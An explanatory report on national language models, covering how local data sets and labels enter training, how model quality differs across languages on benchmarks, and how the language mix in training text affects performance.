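# National data sets, local labelling and reinforcement learning: their effect on how language models behave and how good they are

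## What are national data sets and local labels, and where do they enter training?

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Its knowledge and the way it behaves come from training data. It learns first from an enormous body of text, in which English dominates, and then from a much smaller body of example answers and judgements about which answers are better. A Carnegie Endowment study of Southeast Asian models cites a count from around 2024 in which 73 per cent of existing large models came from the United States and China.

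Many other countries now collect text at home, in their own languages, and pay local people to write and judge answers. A collection of this text is a national data set, the judgements are local labels, and the people who make them are labellers. In principle, both the data sets and the labels can change what a model knows, how well it writes a language and which opinions it favours.

The resulting models go by the name of national or "sovereign" models, a term without an agreed definition. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, reviewed policy reports, industry memos and interviews and settled on a working definition in three parts:

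1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI programme or with public money.
2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers select them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The model's backers present it, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models.

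This broad definition covers both Qwen2, by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Thai model Typhoon, which its makers derived from Llama 3, by the American company Meta. So a national model can be built on a foreign one, including another country's national model.

### From raw text to a finished model

A public laboratory in India that wanted to build a Hindi model would first have to decide whether to train one from scratch or adapt a model that someone else has published. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes the trade-off. Training from scratch gives the laboratory control over every step but takes a lot of data, chips, electricity and engineers. Adapting a model costs far less and still gives the laboratory control of the finished weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). But the developers of most "open" models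 release only the weights, so the laboratory may never learn exactly what text the original model was trained on.

The choice already affects the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers compile its fixed vocabulary from a sample of text. If the sample contains little Hindi, the tokeniser breaks Hindi words into many small fragments. The usual measure of this splitting is the average number of tokens per word. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) needed one tokeniser for nine languages, including Hindi. They compared this average across existing tokenisers on Wikipedia text and chose the one from Google's Gemma models, which has a vocabulary of around 250,000 tokens. If a tokeniser uses four tokens per word instead of two, the model needs twice as many prediction steps to write the same answer and can take in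 only half as much text at once.

A laboratory that trains a model from scratch can fit the tokeniser to its own language, while one that adapts an existing model usually inherits that model's tokeniser. The state-funded AI Singapore has done both with SEA-LION, its family of Southeast Asian models. The first version had a custom tokeniser, but AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the technical description of a model from May 2026, lists the default tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

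In the next stage, pretraining, the model reads up to trillions of tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and phrasing this way, along with the assumptions of the people who wrote the text. This is where the laboratory can add the most local material, such as newspapers, court judgments, schoolbooks and web pages. A model is most likely to learn how an Indian land registry works at this stage, because later stages use far less text.

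Raw text needs cleaning before training, and rules that suit English can damage data in other languages. Penedo and colleagues identify the language of each document, remove near-duplicates, and then filter out poor text with separate thresholds for each language. This cleaning can shrink a national archive a good deal. For Swahili, their models did best when the language filter removed almost 65 per cent of the documents.

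If the laboratory adapts a foreign model instead, it can start from the already trained weights and run the same next-token procedure on the same local text, which is called continued pretraining. This can add vocabulary, facts and fluency, but the local text comes late and is small compared with what the base model was already trained on.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so by training it on example questions with good answers. Local writers can supply questions that people in the country ask, such as how to correct the name on a ration card. They can also write answers in the right register, using the polite Hindi pronoun *aap* where the familiar *tum* would offend. These examples could change the model's tone and how likely it is to answer in Hindi. Fine-tuning is a slow way to add knowledge, since each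 example covers so little.

Preference labels come next. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a labeller picks the better one. For example, if the question is whether a grown son should move out of his parents' house, answer A might stress duty to the family and answer B personal choice. Where the labellers come from plausibly matters most for questions like this. Some governments organise their own labelling programmes.

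Labellers cannot judge every answer the model will ever write, so the developers train a reward model on their choices: a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

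The chance that a labeller prefers A depends only on A's lead, which is A's score minus B's. A lead of 0 gives 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 labellers out of 100 prefer the dutiful answer, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85.

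The formula has no term for who the labellers are. Seventy villagers who all prefer A and thirty city-dwellers who all prefer B produce the same lead for A as a hundred people who each choose A 70% of the time. The formula reduces disagreement between groups to one number, which depends on the make-up of the labelling pool.

The last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Its objective is to maximise

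E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a question, y an answer, π the model in training and π_start a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers the model now writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

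The exact optimum has a simple form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Take the two answers about the son, and suppose they are the only possible ones and the starting model gives each half the time. With β = 1 the optimum is 70/30, the labellers' own split. With β = 0.5 it is 84/16, and with β = 0.1 the dutiful answer takes more than 99.9 per cent. A modest majority among labellers can become near-unanimity in the model. (Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures show a tendency and are not a forecast.)

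But the new probability still depends on the old one. If the starting model would give the dutiful answer once in a million tries, the same lead with β = 0.5 raises that to about five in a million. Labels mostly change the probabilities of things the model can already write, so they are a weak way to supply a fact or an idiom that the earlier stages left out.

For mathematics and code, developers can do without labellers' preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns the reward. Local material can enter as problems, such as Hindi exam questions with known answers, but local taste has little influence on the reward.

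### Who builds from scratch and who adapts

Projects skip stages in practice, and some have changed their approach. AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION, released in December 2023, from scratch, but has since built on foreign models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It built the version 4.5 model based on Qwen3.6 using only model merging and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. The instruction data supplied the Southeast Asian material, while the model learned how to answer from the stronger model, which was also a Qwen. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a catalogue page, lists a version 5 from November 2026, again with Qwen and Gemma in the model names.

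India has backed several groups developing AI models. Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a government briefing, describes BharatGen, launched in June 2025, as the first government-funded, homegrown Indian model to handle text, speech and images. It covers 22 Indian languages. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, won approval in April 2025 to build a sovereign model for public services. Both were among twelve groups that the state's IndiaAI Mission had selected by the end of 2025, and a state platform, AIKosh, offered developers over 5,500 data sets. The briefing says BharatGen's makers used domestic data sets, but "homegrown" could describe either route.

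Switzerland's Apertus is an unusually open model trained from scratch. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, train it on a Swiss supercomputer and disclose the training data and code as well as the weights. CSCS (2026) announced the current version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July. It updates the first release, adding images and audio, and comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

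OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European universities and companies that aims to build open models for all the official languages of the EU and some others. The project's own page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, links to a catalogue of training data and to code for pretraining and later training stages, so this project too does more than adapt someone else's model. The consortium was still presenting its work at events in September 2026.

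The South Korean internet company Naver pretrained HyperCLOVA X instead of adapting a foreign model. Chae and colleagues treat it as one of the clearer cases of a national model and describe its training text as primarily Korean. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that South Korean companies are competing in a government-sponsored contest to build the best homegrown model.

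Smaller projects usually adapt existing models. The Carnegie Endowment study found that Southeast Asian developers mostly fine-tune them because it is cheaper and more convenient, and Latam-GPT in Latin America also started from a foreign base model.

### How much text there is

Cost is one reason to adapt, and scarcity of text is another. Penedo and colleagues extracted documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and about 40 per cent passed the test for English used in FineWeb, an English collection. The team built FineWeb2 from the remaining 60 per cent, which contained the text for all other languages.

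Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but Hindi training text was scarce. The team wanted to train Hindi models on 30 billion tokens for comparison, and only two of the four existing multilingual collections it considered had enough Hindi to do this without repeating the text too often. For English, Hugging Face offers a random sample of 350 billion tokens as a smaller alternative to its full FineWeb collection.

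Published sizes come in different units:

| Collection | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, random sample (English) | 350 billion | tokens, by the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model |
| FineWeb2 (over 1,000 languages) | 5 billion; 20 terabytes | documents; bytes |
| Pretraining text of Qwen3-32B (119 languages) | 36 trillion | tokens |
| Southeast Asian text added for a Qwen-based SEA-LION v4 | over 100 billion | tokens |
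| PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model trained from scratch | 102 billion | tokens |
| MaLLaM, a Malay model trained from scratch | 90 billion | tokens |

These figures are in tokens or bytes, not words, so comparisons between them are approximate. Tokens from two tokenisers are not quite the same unit, and bytes overstate the amount of text in some scripts, because the usual encoding uses three bytes for a Hindi letter and one for an unaccented English letter. These distortions are too small to account for differences of a few hundredfold. Computer Weekly's figures for Qwen3-32B and the SEA-LION model built on it work out at roughly one added Southeast Asian token for every 360 in the base model's training data. Even for the SEA-LION model that AI Singapore trained from scratch, the training content was 64 per cent English and 13 per cent Southeast Asian. That regional share was still far larger than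 in Meta's Llama 2, where the Carnegie Endowment study puts it below 0.5 per cent.

### What the projects claim

Above all, the backers claim that these models understand local culture. The Singaporean minister Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, called SEA-LION "capable of understanding the unique characteristics of our region". The Indian briefing says that BharatGen "captures India's cultural diversity". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for such projects, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". These statements come from interested parties, and they conflate knowing facts about a country with having opinions that resemble those of the people who live there, which can be measured separately.

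MaLLaM's developers used Malaysian text to reduce English-centred bias. Lu and colleagues write that training from scratch lets a government control the values and knowledge in the system. That assumes the developer can predict which values a model will learn from its text and labels.

The claims about quality are more modest. Lu and colleagues argue that commercial models often do poorly in minority languages for lack of data, and that a domestic developer can put those languages first. Tan said that SEA-LION does not compete on global leaderboards, and the Swiss team also says it is not trying to compete with the best private models.

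Other arguments are unrelated to the model's answers. Gordon finds that in Europe "sovereignty" means keeping personal data at home, in the Middle East and much of Asia it means building up local industry, and in smaller economies it means protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access. A country could get all of these from a model trained without any special data about it.

A quarter of the new Southeast Asian models in 2024 were adapted from Qwen, and the Carnegie Endowment study raises the possibility that Qwen carries views filtered to suit the Chinese government. If so, a developer who starts from Qwen to escape a Western slant may take on a Chinese one as well.

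## How much does model quality differ between languages and regions?

The best models now do nearly as well in many other languages as in English, at least on multiple-choice exams. The gap is still wide for smaller models and for languages with little digital text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives scores on Global-MMLU. This test covers 42 languages by translating MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions in English. In Yoruba, a West African language, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 per cent of its English score, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0 per cent of its own.

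The gap has narrowed quickly. In 2024, by Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1 per cent of the English questions correctly and 58.5 per cent of the Yoruba ones. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 37.6 per cent in Yoruba, and guessing would score 25 per cent. The table below compares these models with two from 2025, for which Anthropic published similar figures, and two current ones. Each number in the table is a percentage of the same model's English score.

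| Model | French | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 96.2 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 95.3 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 97.9 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 95.7 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

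The rows are not strictly comparable, because the older scores come from a different translation of MMLU. But the change of translation could hardly explain the 34 points that the Haiku models gained in Yoruba between 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's models started from even lower scores. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests that OpenAI's research partners built with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. On easy school science questions in Hausa, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent. The older model did worse than random guessing would have, probably because it often failed to return a usable answer. GPT-4o was still weak on Yoruba questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, scoring 51.1 per cent.

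Expressing a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can make the gap look smaller than it feels to a user. Suppose Haiku 5.5 gets 90 per cent of answers right in English. If its Yoruba score is 87 per cent of that, it gets about 78 per cent right in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker sees 22 wrong answers in a hundred and an English speaker sees 10. If Fable 5.2 gets 95 per cent right in English, the same calculation for its Yoruba score gives 6.4 wrong answers in a hundred, compared with 5 in English.

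The order of the languages means very little for Fable 5.2. Every language in Anthropic's list except Yoruba scores within one per cent of English, and Anthropic left out up to 1.7 per cent of the questions for any one score because its safety filters blocked them or they went unanswered. The company also ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, so a cheap public chatbot that answers immediately might show a wider gap.

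Averages over many languages hide even more of the differences between them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 94.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa. The average would be the same if the model scored 94.6 per cent in 41 languages and 70 per cent in the other.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

A model may answer a Nepali question about a Nepali festival incorrectly because it lacks information about the festival or because it handles Nepali poorly. Raw accuracy doesn't separate these causes. It can also mislead someone choosing whether to ask in Nepali or English, since a model's information about the festival might come mainly from Nepali text even though the model handles English far better.

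Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure language skill and local knowledge separately. They tested 79 models on 13 languages, treating each language as one locale: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu. The models ranged from small open models with under a billion weights to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

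The team took its "culture-agnostic" questions, which need no local knowledge, from Global-MMLU, using the 2,058 that human reviewers had labelled as such. It took its "culture-specific" questions from tests with local sources, such as CMMLU for Chinese, KMMLU for Korean and MILU for Hindi, and had native speakers keep only those that depended on local knowledge, such as history, law or customs. These culture-specific sets range from 73 questions in Japanese to 1,000 each in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English, and the native speakers removed the poor translations. Each model then answered both kinds of question in English and in the local language.

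The team did not compare percentages directly, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(correct answer) = sigmoid(θ − b)

Here b is the difficulty of a question and θ is the ability of the language model. The sigmoid is the same function that turns a reward model's scores into choices. A question keeps one difficulty in both languages, while each language model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. The three gaps are differences between those abilities:

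- GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse the model handles the local language in general. LocalGap combines this weakness with any advantage the local language has for local facts, so subtracting one from the other should leave only that advantage.

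The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of general questions correctly in English. Its odds are 70 to 30, and the logarithm of that is 0.85. The average GlobalGap in the study was −0.79, which leaves 0.06, and the sigmoid turns this back into 51 per cent. A model at 95 per cent in English would fall only to 90. (This arithmetic treats all questions as equally hard. With a mixture of easy and hard ones, the average falls somewhat less.)

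No model had a positive GlobalGap in any language. Even in French and Chinese the averages were −0.37 and −0.44. The handicap was largest in languages with the fewest digital resources. Zhang and colleagues took each language's resource level from a 2020 classification. English is at level 5, and the 13 languages fall on levels 1 to 4:

| Resource level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
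|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Across the 13 languages, resource level correlated strongly with GlobalGap (r = 0.84) and a little less with LocalGap (r = 0.69). KnowledgeGap showed no clear trend with resource level (r = −0.30) and was positive in 98 per cent of model-language pairs.

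The Telugu and Nepali row shows how an advantage can be hidden. If a model answers 70 per cent of the local questions correctly in English, the average LocalGap means it gets 64 per cent in the local language, so a user would do better to ask in English. But if the full language handicap of −1.22 applied to these questions, the model would get only 41 per cent. Something about asking local questions in the local language offsets most of that handicap, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as easier access to local knowledge.

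The advantage of asking local questions in the local language is easier to see in stronger models. The four commercial models had some of the smallest language handicaps and answered most local questions better in the local language than in English. LocalGap also tended to rise with model size in four families of open models, although it was roughly flat for Qwen 3.

### Home-built models

Models did better in the language of the region where they were built. Two models from the United Arab Emirates had an average LocalGap of +0.82 in Arabic, compared with −0.12 for models from elsewhere. An Arabic speaker with a question about local history would do better to ask an Emirati model in Arabic, but the choice of language would make little difference with most of the other models.

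The KnowledgeGap figures show the same pattern. Chinese models averaged +1.44 in Chinese, against +0.74 for other models. Emirati models averaged +1.25 in Arabic, against +0.65, and French models averaged +1.05 in French, against +0.75. However, two pan-European models had no lead in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek, where both they and the other models averaged +0.64. The groups are tiny, with six Chinese models and three French ones.

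These gaps compare a model with itself in another language, so they do not measure its overall level of knowledge. An Emirati model could have a large KnowledgeGap in Arabic and still answer questions about the Gulf less accurately than GPT-5.4. The study also treats Arabic as a single locale, so the results don't show whether a model answers questions about Egypt more accurately than questions about Oman.

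Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that other teams had each adapted to a single language: two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five answered the local questions better in the language they were adapted to than in English, and had a smaller GlobalGap than the average general model. The KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 above the general models' average for the Greek and Polish models, but 0.16 below it for the Persian and Arabic ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adaptation added local knowledge in Greek and Polish but mostly language skill in Persian and Arabic.

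The comparison uses the average of all general models in the same language as its baseline, but a better baseline would be the model each team started from. If the Polish developers picked a starting model that was already good at Polish, some of the improvement attributed to adaptation would come from that choice.

### Is the hidden advantage really knowledge?

A positive KnowledgeGap could also be an effect of translation. The culture-agnostic questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the culture-specific questions were written in the local language and translated into English. If a model scored 0.3 logits higher on originals than on translations, GlobalGap would be −0.3 and LocalGap would be +0.3. KnowledgeGap would then be +0.6 even if the model could recall local facts equally well in both languages.

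Models could well score higher on test questions in their original language than on translated ones. A translation can lose a pun, a legal term or the familiar name of a dish. A model may also have memorised the answers from a copy of the original exam in its web pretraining data.

Native speakers rated between 0 per cent (Telugu) and 7 per cent (Nepali) of the English translations of local questions as poor, which makes translation errors less likely to explain the results on those questions. But hired reviewers spent only around two hours on each set, which would allow about seven seconds a question for a set of 1,000. The study also relied on Global-MMLU for the quality of translations from English, and checking translations can't rule out that models had memorised the exams.

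Every model answered the same questions, so bad translations cannot explain why home-built models had larger gaps. Memorised exams might explain it, if a Chinese company collects more Chinese exam papers than Meta does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do poorly in a local language largely because their skill in it is limited, not because they lack knowledge. The handicap on general questions is well supported. It is much less certain how much local knowledge that handicap hides, and the true advantage may be smaller than the figures suggest.

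The study used only multiple-choice questions, and the open models answered without step-by-step reasoning. It excluded models that scored 35 per cent or less on any of the question sets, so its average leaves out the weakest models. It also did not test how well models write Nepali, which matters to someone who wants a letter to a landlord.

The study's average gap is probably far larger than the current gap for Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer and reasons at length before answering. But most national projects cannot build on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the weights. They start from open models like most of those in the study, so they have to overcome the same handicaps.

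### Faults in the tests

A translated test keeps the assumptions of the country it came from. If a model scores well on questions about the American constitution translated into Yoruba, it reads Yoruba well enough to use what it knows about the United States, but that knowledge could be of little help to a Nigerian tenant asking about their rights. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only the culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU, whereas Anthropic's scores cover the whole test.

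Some test tasks make no sense when translated. An instruction to answer in capital letters is easy to check in English but meaningless in Hindi, whose script has none. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat describe a set of tests for Indian languages that takes this into account. They translate English tests of skills such as mathematics and code, correct the translations and have native speakers review them. They argue that tests of local knowledge, cultural context and some kinds of interaction may need local adaptation or local authors from the start. When they ran open models through the whole set, results varied substantially between tasks and between languages.

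Two of the existing tests in the survey depend less on translation. MILU consists of questions about Indian subjects in ten Indian languages and English, and IndicIFEval consists of instruction-following tasks adapted to the local setting. On MILU, Anthropic measured an average of 93.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.3 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. This is strong evidence that a foreign model can contain a good deal of knowledge about India, though the average could again hide poor performance in one language.

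Locally written tests can also be faulty. A question may have a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or a missing line of text. Such faults are common enough that even English tests need checking. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite an audit that found defects in the English test MMLU, and other work that traced errors in multilingual tests to both the translation and the original questions.

Faulty questions distort the measured gap between languages most for strong models. Suppose 4 per cent of the questions in a Hindi version have a wrong answer key and the English version has no such errors. A model that gets 95 per cent right in English would drop to about 91 in Hindi with no loss of skill. That is a gap of −0.6 logits, most of the average handicap that Zhang and colleagues found. A model that gets 70 per cent right in English would drop to 67, a gap of only −0.13 logits.

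For the same reason, a score of 93 per cent on MILU is hard to interpret without an audit of the questions. The remaining 7 per cent could be mostly the model's mistakes or mostly faulty questions. Fable 5.1 leads its predecessor, Fable 5, by a tenth of a point on this test, and correcting a few questions could reverse their order.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the answers need a grader, and developers increasingly use another language model to grade them. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite a study in which agreement between human and model graders varied across Indian languages. A model that is weak in Odia may miss bad Odia in the answers it grades.

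### What could cause the gaps

A gap in the amount of text between languages clearly does not lead to a gap of similar size in exam results. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat put FineWeb at over 14 trillion English words and the Hindi part of FineWeb2 at 11.17 billion, more than a thousand times less, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 0.6 per cent lower in Hindi than in English. Anthropic's training text may have a different mix of languages. The model has probably learnt much of what it needs for a Hindi exam from other languages.

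The correlation of 0.84 between resources and language skill fits the idea that more text helps, but it is based on 13 languages, and those with little text differ from French in other ways. A tokeniser may split their words into more fragments, developers may collect fewer example answers in them, and good translators of test questions may be harder to find. All of these would also lower the scores.

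Comparing models from different countries does not show why one is better than another. An Emirati model and an American one differ in their Arabic training text, but also in size, tokeniser, fine-tuning and preference labels. Even if one is much better at Arabic, any of these differences could be the cause, and the comparison cannot establish whether local labellers contributed anything. To measure the effect of the text, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text.

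## How does the mix of languages in the training text affect quality?

Adding other languages to the training text usually helps a language with little text of its own, and slightly slows the learning of one with plenty. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. Some models were trained on one language, some on two, and others on up to 420, using text from MADLAD-400, a public collection of web pages.

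The team scored each model by its loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. They adjusted the loss to make it comparable across languages that the tokeniser splits differently.

### What text in another language is worth

The formula they fitted to the results has three parts:

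L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

N is the number of weights and D_eff is the effective amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D_eff grows. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The effective amount of text counts other languages at a discount:

D_eff = S(D_target) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

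If the target language is Catalan, D_target is the number of Catalan tokens the model reads. Each D_i is the number of tokens in one of the three languages that most often accompany Catalan in the training mixes, and D_other is the number of all remaining tokens. Each τ converts tokens from outside Catalan into an equivalent number of Catalan tokens. If τ for Spanish were 0.1, ten Spanish tokens would count as one Catalan token.

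The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U different tokens and the model reads D, then S(D) = D up to the end of the first pass. After that

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. With λ = 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, four passes are worth 3.6 passes' worth of fresh text and twenty are worth 9.5. No number of passes could be worth more than 11.

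The team tested the formula by predicting losses for language mixes left out of the fit. The formula explained 82 per cent of the variation, against 70 per cent for an earlier multilingual formula. When the team grouped all the other languages together, the figure fell to 66 per cent, so it matters which languages are in the mix.

### Which languages help each other

To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained half on the target and half on a partner. The transfer score is

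(2d − d_bi) / d

Here d is 42 billion tokens, the amount used to train the single-language model, and d_bi is the total the two-language model needed to reach the same loss in the target language. A score of 0 means the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the partner language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean text in the partner language was as useful as text in the target language.

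The average pair scored −0.23 if the two languages shared a script and −0.39 if they did not. By the formula, the two-language model needed about 47 or 50 billion tokens of the target language, respectively, where 42 billion had been enough without a partner. Being in the same language family also helped, though less than sharing a script. The best pairs were close relatives, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

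English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and, oddly, Hebrew with 11. The team measured only 80 to 90 language pairs directly. They estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's losses changed when they trained it further on one language, so a surprising result for a single partner could be an error in the estimate.

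Training on one language often helped a second without the second helping the first. Across all pairs, the benefit from language A to language B had almost no correlation with the benefit from B to A (r = −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian did not. A developer choosing a language to pair with Persian therefore needs the scores that measure how much each candidate helps Persian. Badly matched languages did less harm to larger models than to smaller ones.

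*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found that kinship between languages mattered less. The study trained models with 1.1 billion weights on smaller Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked equally well as long as they made up no more than half the text. At 60 per cent and above, when little text was left for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss.

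### The cost of adding languages

A model of fixed size can get worse at the languages it already handles when its developers add more, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on up to 50 languages in equal shares, and fitted

L(K, N, D) = E + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages and D is now the number of tokens per language. The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a laboratory goes from 5 languages to 20 and keeps the model size and the text per language the same, the second term rises by 16 per cent (4^0.11 = 1.16), because more languages have to share the same weights. The third term falls by 5 per cent (4^−0.04 = 0.95), because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

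To keep the loss where it was, the laboratory has to enlarge the model. The way to serve r times as many languages with the least compute is to multiply the number of weights by r^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by r^(ψ/β). For r = 4, the fitted values give factors of 1.4 and 0.685. A model with 2 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens in each of 5 languages, would need 2.8 billion weights and 13.7 billion tokens per language to cover 20 languages. That is 32 per cent less text per language but 2.74 times as much in total. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so it is multiplied by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8.

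Four separate models of the original size, each with its own five languages, would need 4 times the original compute. The joint model saves only about 4 per cent of that, and each token it generates takes 1.4 times as much compute. The main saving is in training text, so a group of countries with little text each would gain more from a joint model than a group that is mainly short of chips.

### Why other experiments find little or no curse

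Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of training languages from 25 to 400 and found almost no harm. Their models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 per cent were English in every run. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The average English benchmark score fell from 50.1 to 49.6 per cent, well within the margin of error. Losses in the other large languages were also stable.

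The result changed when the team used temperature sampling to give small languages a larger share. This method raises each language's amount of text to a power below 1, here about 0.3, before computing the shares. A language with a thousandth as much text as German then gets about an eighth of German's share, instead of a thousandth. With this sampling, the loss on languages already in the mix rose by up to about 0.1 as the mix grew from 25 to 400 languages.

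This explains much of the disagreement with ATLAS, which gave all languages equal shares. In natural proportions, the 375 added languages make up so little of the text that the model trains on nearly the same data as before. Its quality in the larger languages drops little, but it probably doesn't learn much of the small ones. A laboratory that wants a model to be good at a small language has to give that language more than its natural share, which makes the model worse at the larger ones.

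Part of that drop in quality comes from taking text away from the larger languages. Foroutan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, keeping the number of tokens for the earlier languages fixed as they added new ones. Losses stayed stable when they sampled languages in their natural proportions, and rose less than before with temperature sampling. They attribute the remaining rise to the model's limited size and to noisy text in the smallest languages, not to the number of languages itself.

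Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the size explanation more directly in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (in this study, one per layer). This gives it more room to store what it learns with nearly the same computation per token. The team compared the loss in 12 languages between models trained on only those 12 and models trained on 200, with equal text per language.

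In ordinary models the wider mix raised the loss by 0.0796, so the right next token got about 8 per cent less probability. In models with 32 experts the rise was 0.0135, or 83 per cent less. When the team repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starts, the reduction was between 66 and 84 per cent. The extra capacity removed so much of the penalty that noisy text is probably not the only cause.

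Dag's largest models also did better with 200 languages early in training but worse later, so an experiment that stops early can miss the curse of multilinguality. Those models were trained on up to 54 tokens per active weight, while Foroutan's 3-billion-weight models were trained on about 33. However, none of Dag's models in this comparison used more than 590 million weights per token, so the figures may not apply to models of the size that national projects train.

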